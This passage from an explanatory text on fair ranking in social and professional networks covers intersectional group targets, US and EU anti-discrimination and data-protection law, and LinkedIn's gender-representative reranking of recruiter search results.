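People also belong to several groups at once, and fair totals for each attribute don't guarantee fair totals for the combinations. Suppose Black women, Black men, white women and white men each make up a quarter of a network. If Black men and white women each hold half of the score, then women hold half and Black people hold half, but Black women hold none.

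Setting a target for every combination solves this, because adding up those targets gives the total for each attribute. Kariotakis and Konar do so on the Twitch networks, where the four groups combine whether streamers use mature language with whether they are Twitch partners. But combining attributes makes the groups smaller. The smallest group in the German network has 235 of 9,498 users. In the London Instagram data, combining two genders with three races would give six groups, and if gender and race are unrelated, only about 700 of the 53,902 users would be Asian men. Label errors also put more people in the wrong group, since both of a person's labels must be right.

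### US and EU law

US law is much stricter about ranking people for jobs than about suggesting accounts to follow. Since 1991, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act has barred employers from adjusting scores on employment-related tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Multiplying all women's scores by 1.9 looks like such an adjustment, though courts would have to decide whether a network score used to shortlist candidates counts as a test. The four-fifths rule helps identify a disparity but doesn't permit employers to correct it this way. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against unequal outcomes, although workers can still sue under Title VII.

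In the EU, the first obstacle is labelling the groups lawfully, because the General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing data on ethnic origin, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. Gender is not on that list, so the gender labels for dblp would face fewer restrictions than the political labels for Twitter. The prohibition also applies to attributes that are inferred instead of asked for, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that it covers data that reveal such facts indirectly.

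The EU's AI Act of 2024 includes an exception that lets providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Systems that rank job applicants count as high-risk, but systems that suggest friends do not. Fixed targets may also raise a legal problem in hiring. The European Court of Justice ruled in 1995 against giving women automatic priority over equally qualified men, but in 1997 it accepted a similar rule that allowed for individual exceptions.

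### Use on live services

The experiments with fair PageRank used stored copies of networks, so they can't show how users would respond to the new rankings. A related method has been tested on a live service. LinkedIn reorders the candidates in recruiters' search results so that the gender mix near the top reflects the mix among all members who match the search (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019). In a trial, the number of searches with representative results nearly tripled, with no significant change in the company's business measures, and LinkedIn then introduced the method for all users of its recruiting product.

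LinkedIn's method corrects the list without changing the underlying scores. Its target is a group's share of the people who match the search, rather than of everyone in the network, so any bias in the recruiter's search terms carries over into the target.
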